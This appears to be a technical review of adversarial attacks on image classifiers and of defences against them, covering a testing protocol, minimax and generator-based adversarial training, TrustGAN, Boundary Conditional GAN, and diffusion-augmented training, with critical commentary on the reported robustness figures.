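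Teixeira and colleagues also calculate a relative score, which replaces the fixed 0.5 with the output of a group of classifiers that were not used to train AmbiGAN. ConvNext scores 0.91–0.95 on this measure and ViT 0.77–0.86. The relative score does not assume that a classifier should output exactly 0.5 for every image, but it still evaluates one classifier by comparing it with the uncertainty of others.

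Stronger evidence comes from the 8s and 9s in AmbiguousMNIST, where ConvNext scored 0.97 and ViT 0.92. Weiss and colleagues found that 37% of that collection's supposedly ambiguous images have a clear label. If the same were true of the 8s and 9s, and the rest deserved an output of 0.5, an ideal classifier would score about 0.73, well below both networks. The estimate is rough, because many of the remaining images may lean towards one digit, but it makes at least some overconfidence likely.

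Even real overconfidence may be easy to correct with temperature scaling, which doesn't change any of a classifier's answers. If ConvNext gives every image a confidence of 99%, dividing its logits by four lowers the confidence to 76% and the hubris from 0.96 to 0.52. A fair comparison would first calibrate both networks on the same ordinary data, then check that they are less confident on ambiguous images than on clear ones. Without that check, a useless classifier that always outputs 0.5 would get a perfect hubris score.

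### A test protocol

The weaknesses of these tests suggest what a convincing one should include:

1. Access. The tester states what the attacker can see and gives it the whole defended system, including any step that alters the image before classification. A black-box test also needs the number of queries, because AdvGAN's black-box results depended on querying the target throughout training.
2. Budget. Every attack that alters an existing image gets the same norm and the same limit, and the tester repeats the test with larger limits to check that success rises as it should. For generators that start from a latent code, the tester instead fixes the number of predictions that the target may make and reports how many images people recognise.
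3. Retraining. The attacker trains against the final, defended classifier, and trains again whenever the classifier changes. An old generator measures only transfer. If the defence blocks gradients, the attacker needs an approximation such as BPDA or a search that uses none.
4. Several seeds. One training run may collapse by bad luck. Teixeira and colleagues trained with three seeds per dataset, and *Auto-ART* uses five. The best run matters most for security, because a real attacker would keep it, while the spread shows how reliable the method is.
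5. Known faults. Before trusting a search that finds nothing, the tester can plant a fault and see whether the search finds it. Dunn and colleagues trained classifiers to rely on an irrelevant feature, such as telling castles from palaces by whether the sky is cloudy. Their generator exposed such faults, while the existing methods they tried did not.
6. Human labels. People name what they see without knowing the intended class, and may choose several classes or none. Ordinary images mixed in among the generated ones show how often people disagree anyway. If an attack changes the answer on 200 of 1,000 images and people confirm 60 of 100 chosen at random from those 200, the estimated rate of real errors is 12%, not 20%.
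7. Per-input attacks. The tester runs projected gradient descent and AutoAttack on the same images and budget as any perturbation generator, and counts an image as resisted only if every attack fails. The results for each image also show whether the generator found errors that the other attacks missed, which is the main reason to train one for testing.

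## Training a classifier against its attacker

Training a classifier on inputs it gets wrong can correct those errors. But each correction changes the classifier, and the new version may have weaknesses that the old inputs don't expose. Adversarial training therefore repeats the attack throughout training.

### A minimum over a maximum

Mądry and colleagues wrote this kind of training as a minimax problem:

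min over θ of the average of [ max over δ, with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε, of L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ]

Here θ stands for the classifier's weights. The inner maximum is the loss under the most damaging perturbation that the budget allows for one image. The outer minimum is over the weights, which training adjusts to lower that loss. In practice, each update perturbs a batch of images using projected gradient descent, then trains the classifier on the perturbed images with their original labels.

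The earlier example with a visible shape and a faint texture shows how this changes what a classifier learns. The attacker can change each feature by 0.2:

| Classifier | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Shape and texture | 98.7% | 7.6% |
| Shape alone | 84.1% | 78.8% |

Ordinary training selects the first classifier, and minimax training selects the second. The texture helps only while nobody tampers with it, so making the classifier robust here lowers its ordinary accuracy by almost 15 percentage points.

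According to Johnson and Rim, searching for perturbations with K steps of projected gradient descent makes training take roughly K times as long as usual. They describe three ways to save time: reusing gradients between updates, taking fewer steps while correcting the instability this causes, and replacing the search with a penalty on how sharply the loss changes around each image. A trained attacker can also save time because it perturbs an image in a single forward pass.

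### A network in place of the search

With an attacker network g, whose weights are φ, the problem becomes:

min over θ, max over φ, of the average of L(f_θ(x + g_φ(x)), y)

The attacker network cannot cause a larger loss than the worst perturbation within its budget, so the classifier is minimising only a lower bound on its worst-case loss. That bound can fall because the classifier has become robust or because the attacker has become weak, and the training loss alone does not show which.

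Baronov and colleagues proved a bound on an attacker's shortfall. The bound assumes a fixed classifier and depends partly on how far the attacker's training is from finished. In joint training, the classifier keeps changing, so the attacker's training is never finished.

### One round of updates

An early method of this kind came from Lee, Han and Lee (2017), in *Generative Adversarial Trainer*. Their generator does not see the image itself. It receives the gradient Δ, which shows how the probability of the correct class changes with each pixel, and turns this into a perturbation. Its loss is:

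generator's loss = probability of the correct class after the change + c · ‖G(Δ)‖²

One round has five steps:

1. Take a batch of images and compute Δ for each.
2. Pass the gradients through the generator, add the resulting perturbations to the images, and classify them.
3. Update the generator once to lower its loss, keeping the classifier fixed.
4. Take a new batch and perturb it with the updated generator.
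5. Update the classifier once, giving equal weight to its loss on the original images and on the perturbed ones.

Lee, Han and Lee argue that one generator update per round is enough if the classifier changes slowly. But the learning rate, which sets the size of each update, was 0.001 for their classifier and 0.000001 for their generator. The classifier could probably adapt to the generator's perturbations much faster than the generator could find new ones.

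The penalty c also limits the attack. Suppose c is 0.1 and the correct class has a probability of 0.9. A perturbation with a squared length of 2 that lowers the probability to 0.3 reduces the loss from 0.9 to 0.5. If the classifier becomes more robust and the same drop requires a squared length of 7, the loss would be 1.0, so leaving the image unchanged would give a lower loss. Lee, Han and Lee see an advantage in using perturbations of different sizes, because some images are easier to attack than others. However, the generator may stop attacking images that are difficult but still vulnerable.

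### Better accuracy, but only a weak test

Lee, Han and Lee tested small CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 classifiers against two one-step gradient attacks. One used each classifier's own gradients, and the other transferred images from a separate network. Classifiers trained with their method resisted both attacks better than those trained with the fast gradient sign method. The tests did not include a multi-step attack or a new generator trained against the finished classifier, so the results would not count as evidence of robustness today.

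The gain in ordinary accuracy is better supported because it is averaged over 50 training runs. Accuracy rose from 77.5% to 80.3% on CIFAR-10 and from 44.3% to 50.4% on CIFAR-100. Dropout, a standard technique that randomly switches off units during training, reached only 78.5% and 46.3%. However, the network was deliberately small, which left more room for improvement. Strong adversarial training usually lowers ordinary accuracy, so the generator may have helped mainly by adding useful variation to the training images.

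The method was also slow, taking three to four times as long as training with the fast gradient sign method. If the latter takes about twice as long as ordinary training, the generator method takes six to eight times as long, about the same as training with five to seven steps of projected gradient descent.

### An attacker that stopped working

Dhillon and Pavse, in *Generative Adversarial Networks for Adversarial Training*, tried a similar scheme on MNIST. Their attacker sees the image and can change each pixel by at most 0.1. They first trained it against a fixed, ordinary classifier, and then trained attackers and classifiers together:

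| Classifier | Attack | Accuracy kept |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | None | 98.26% |
| Ordinary | Fast gradient sign method | 85.42% |
| Ordinary | Trained attacker, better of two versions | 20.41% |
| Trained jointly with an attacker | Its own attacker | About 97% |

Dhillon and Pavse conclude that their attackers had not learned to fool the classifiers well. The last row could also mean that the classifier had become very robust, but under the fast gradient sign method, a classifier trained on that method's own examples did better than the jointly trained classifiers at almost every budget. The exception was a budget of 0.1, where one jointly trained classifier did better.

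They suggest that the attacker's larger number of weights may be the cause, but changing the learning rates or updating the attacker more often did not help. The network could produce a strong attack, since the same design had reduced the ordinary classifier's accuracy to 20.41%. Freezing each finished classifier and training a new attacker against it would have been a more informative test. The fast gradient sign method is a poor substitute because it left the ordinary classifier with 85% accuracy, when a far more damaging attack existed within the same limit on perturbation size.

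These two studies fall well short of current testing standards. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) cites a well-known checklist that calls for adaptive attacks, several kinds of attack, and a check that each attack has converged.

### A few patterns at a time

The main weakness of joint training is that an attacker network can settle on a few patterns. Poursaeed and colleagues' generators did this even against fixed classifiers.

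Suppose ten different patterns can each reduce a classifier's accuracy to 20%, and the attacker has learned one of them. The classifier learns to resist that pattern, and its accuracy against the attacker rises to 97%, but the other nine patterns still work. If the attacker then moves to a second pattern, the classifier may learn to resist it and forget the first, so the two networks can keep cycling through patterns without the classifier becoming robust to all ten.

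Projected gradient descent is less prone to this because it searches afresh for each image instead of relying on learned patterns. It uses the classifier's current gradients and often starts from a random point.

Making the attacker random is a partial remedy. *A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness* trains the classifier on random draws from the generator, but draws that vary around one average perturbation may still miss a very different one.

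Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Power of Many*, try to prevent the attacker from specialising in one classifier. They give the attacked classifier new random weights at the start of each pass through the data and keep them fixed for that pass. After ten passes they freeze the attacker and use it to alter training images for the final classifier. As they describe it, the attacker trains only against untrained networks, so it is unclear how it could learn the weaknesses of a trained one.

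The method is much faster than training with projected gradient descent. These are their results for CIFAR-10, where RandAugment, random erasing and AugMix are standard ways of varying training images:

| Training method | No attack | One-step attack | Projected gradient descent | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Projected gradient descent | 78.5% | 49.0% | 68.0% | 10 h 43 min |
| Generator and RandAugment | 91.4% | 46.9% | 33.6% | 2 h 2 min |
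| Generator, random erasing and AugMix | 92.3% | 54.6% | 48.8% | 6 h 59 min |

If the results are right, the generator saves between a third and four fifths of the time but leaves the classifier much weaker against projected gradient descent. The first row is suspicious, though, because a multi-step attack should do at least as much damage as a single-step one. The classifier kept 68.0% accuracy against the multi-step attack and only 49.0% against the single-step one.

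The generator's contribution is also doubtful. A classifier trained with random erasing, AugMix and softened labels (which ask for slightly less than 100% confidence in the correct class), but without adversarial examples, kept 33.6% accuracy under projected gradient descent. Classifiers trained without adversarial examples usually keep almost no accuracy against a strong attack. Softened labels may have masked the gradients. Wang, Li and colleagues did not use AutoAttack, which could have tested this.

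### Learning to withhold confidence

TrustGAN tackles repetition more directly, though for a different purpose. Its attacker produces inputs that make the classifier confident without good reason, and the classifier learns to be undecided about them. du Mas des Bourboux (2022), in *TrustGAN*, uses three steps for each batch:

1. Update the attacker, which turns random numbers into inputs, so that the classifier becomes more confident about them.
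2. Update the classifier to give every class the same probability on the attacker's inputs.
3. Update the classifier in the usual way on real, labelled data.

Unlike the similar method of Sricharan and Srivastava, TrustGAN has no discriminator, so nothing explicitly prevents the attacker from drawing a digit that looks real, which the classifier would then wrongly learn to doubt. The real digits in the third step counteract this.

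The attacker's loss has two terms that reward variety, both computed on pairs of generated inputs. The first is roughly 1/(1 + d), where d is the average squared difference between the two inputs, so it falls from 1 for identical inputs to 0.5 when d is 1. The second is lower when the classifier gives the two inputs different labels. Both terms give more weight to pairs generated from very different random numbers.

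TrustGAN also stores old versions of the attacker. By default, it uses one of them in 10% of the second steps so that the classifier does not forget earlier attacks. These measures address both the attacker's repetition and the classifier's forgetting. But du Mas des Bourboux recommends an attacker much smaller than the classifier, because a stronger one can prevent the classifier from learning its main task. The attacker's small size limits what it can find.

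The two applications were handwritten digits and radio signals. For digits, the unfamiliar inputs were clothing and one colour channel of CIFAR-10 photographs. The radio classifier identified modulation, the way a signal carries information, and the unfamiliar inputs were signals with modulations that were not in its training data. The table shows how many unfamiliar inputs received at least 90% confidence, on a scale where an even spread over all classes counts as 0%:

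| Trained on | Unfamiliar inputs | Standard training | TrustGAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | Clothing | 57% | 0.10% |
| Digits | Photographs | 28% | 0.18% |
| Radio signals | Other modulations | 81% | 0.0% |

Accuracy on familiar data stayed at about 99% for digits and 98% for radio signals. The improvement is large, but clothes and photographs look nothing like digits, so handwritten letters would have been a harder test. The unfamiliar radio signals came from a different collection, and the classifier may have reacted to how that collection was made. Signals from it with familiar modulations could have tested this, but du Mas des Bourboux removed them.

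These results also provide little evidence about deliberate attacks, because nobody trained a new attacker against the finished classifier to see whether confident mistakes were still easy to find.

### Retraining on labelled border samples

TrustGAN trains the classifier to give all classes the same probability on generated inputs, so those inputs need no correct class. *Enhancing the Robustness of Deep Neural Networks by Boundary Conditional GAN* (Sun, Zhu and Lin, 2019) introduced a method that requires a class for each generated image. Boundary Conditional GAN trains a generator to produce images of a requested class near a frozen classifier's decision boundary, then retrains the classifier on those images with the requested classes as labels. Ordinary images stay in the training data to preserve accuracy.

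The generator's loss adds the same term that Lee, Lee and colleagues used to find unfamiliar inputs, a penalty on uneven output probabilities.

Sun and colleagues reason that any particular attack finds only some of the directions in which an image is vulnerable, while border samples could represent almost all of them. The second claim is doubtful because a generator's outputs can vary in no more directions than there are numbers in its latent code, often about a hundred, while a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values. Small perturbations can therefore change an image in directions in which the generator's outputs never vary.

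With ten classes, the added term is lowest when all ten have equal probability, not at the usual border between two classes. For an image exactly on that border, with two classes at 46% each and the other eight at 1% each, the term is 1.54. That is only slightly lower than the 1.85 for an image the classifier labels confidently, with one class at 91% and the other nine at 1% each.

The method also assumes that a generated image keeps its requested label. There are three possibilities:

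- The image clearly shows the requested class, and the classifier is wrong to hesitate. Retraining on it should help.
- The image is truly ambiguous. If the generator draws similar images when asked for a 4 and for a 9, the labels contradict each other, and the classifier can do no better than divide its probability between the two.
- The image shows another class. Retraining then teaches the classifier a mistake.

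The generator's loss does not reliably separate these cases, and Sun and colleagues did not ask people to label the images. They acknowledge that some were misclassified and blame these for the drop in ordinary accuracy, from 99.2% to 97.7% on MNIST and from 90.9% to 85.4% on Fashion-MNIST. People who checked Sinvad's digits found that many had lost their original label, which is another reason to doubt the premise. It probably holds for many images but not all.

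The reported robustness is remarkable. The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10. Defensive distillation, an older defence, trains a network on the softened outputs of another:

| Defence | No attack | One step, budget 0.01 | One step, budget 0.03 | Projected gradient descent | Carlini and Wagner's attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training on projected gradient descent | 76.2% | 68.3% | 54.3% | 38.9% | 34.4% |
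| Defensive distillation | 84.9% | 75.7% | 75.5% | 75.1% | 0.0% |
| Boundary Conditional GAN | 80.9% | 80.3% | 80.2% | 80.2% | 80.7% |

The steady accuracy in the last row looks more like a failure of the attacks than the consistent robustness Sun and colleagues see in it. Tripling the budget lowered accuracy by only 0.1 percentage points. Carlini and Wagner's attack has no fixed budget, so it should fool almost any classifier by changing the image enough, yet here it had almost no effect. Accuracy with defensive distillation was similarly steady under the gradient attacks but fell to zero under Carlini and Wagner's. If the last row were right, a small network from 2019 would probably be more robust than the classifier that led RobustBench in April 2026 with 73.71%.

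### Generated images as ordinary training data

A generator can also help without attacking the classifier. In *Rob-GAN*, Liu and Hsieh found that adversarial training made classifiers robust on the images used in training but much less so on new ones. So they used a GAN to supply extra training images and projected gradient descent to generate the attacks. This raised CIFAR-10 accuracy under attack from 53.7% to 57.4% with changes of up to 0.04 on a scale from −1 to 1, and from 23.6% to 30.3% with changes of up to 0.08. Accuracy without attack barely changed.

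They tested only with projected gradient descent, but the strongest adversarial training of 2025 and 2026 still divides the work in the same way, combining a per-image gradient search with millions of images from a diffusion model. The diffusion model generates ordinary examples of a requested class, without receiving gradients from the classifier or targeting its border, so the labels are more likely to be right than those of border samples.

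*Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (Huang, Chen and Lin, 2026) describes the recipe for CIFAR-10, which runs ten steps of projected gradient descent within the standard budget of 8 and uses up to 50 million generated images. The loss, TRADES, is the ordinary loss plus a penalty, weighted by β, for differences between the classifier's outputs on the original and altered images. One network kept 63.96% accuracy under AutoAttack with a million generated images and 67.31% with 20 million, although the second version also trained three times as long.

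Wu, Song and colleagues, in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, used the same 50 million images in 2025 to train vision transformers. To find the best mixture of real and generated images, they trained a smaller model on different proportions and tested it with 40 steps of projected gradient descent:

| Share of generated images | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy under attack |
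|---|---|---|
| 0% | 77.2% | 56.9% |
| 20% | 91.3% | 66.7% |
| 50% | 93.3% | 71.3% |
| 90% | 94.4% | 73.8% |
| 100% | 94.4% | 73.6% |

Generated images alone worked almost as well as the best mixture. The real images still matter, because the diffusion model learned from them.

Wu and colleagues' largest model reached 95.76% accuracy without attack and 74.97% under AutoAttack. Its accuracy under attack is higher than that of RobustBench's leader in April 2026, but this result comes from AutoAttack alone, and an adaptive attack might lower it. Its accuracy without attack is still below the 99.5% that Bunzel gives for the best ordinary classifier.

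Diffusion models can provide training targets as well as images. Huang and colleagues also train the classifier to make its internal representation of an attacked image resemble a frozen diffusion model's representation of the original. This raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 71.31% to 72.03% for a vision transformer on CIFAR-10, and from 54.34% to 56.42% for a convolutional network on ImageNet, where the attack budget was 4.

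Neither recipe includes a learned attacker. With ten search steps for every weight update, the search takes roughly ten elevenths of the gradient computations, so a generator that was equally strong and took little compute to keep up to date could make training several times faster. But Johnson and Rim point out that minimax training with a gradient search has consistently withstood adaptive attacks, while none of the classifiers trained against a generator in these studies has a published AutoAttack result.
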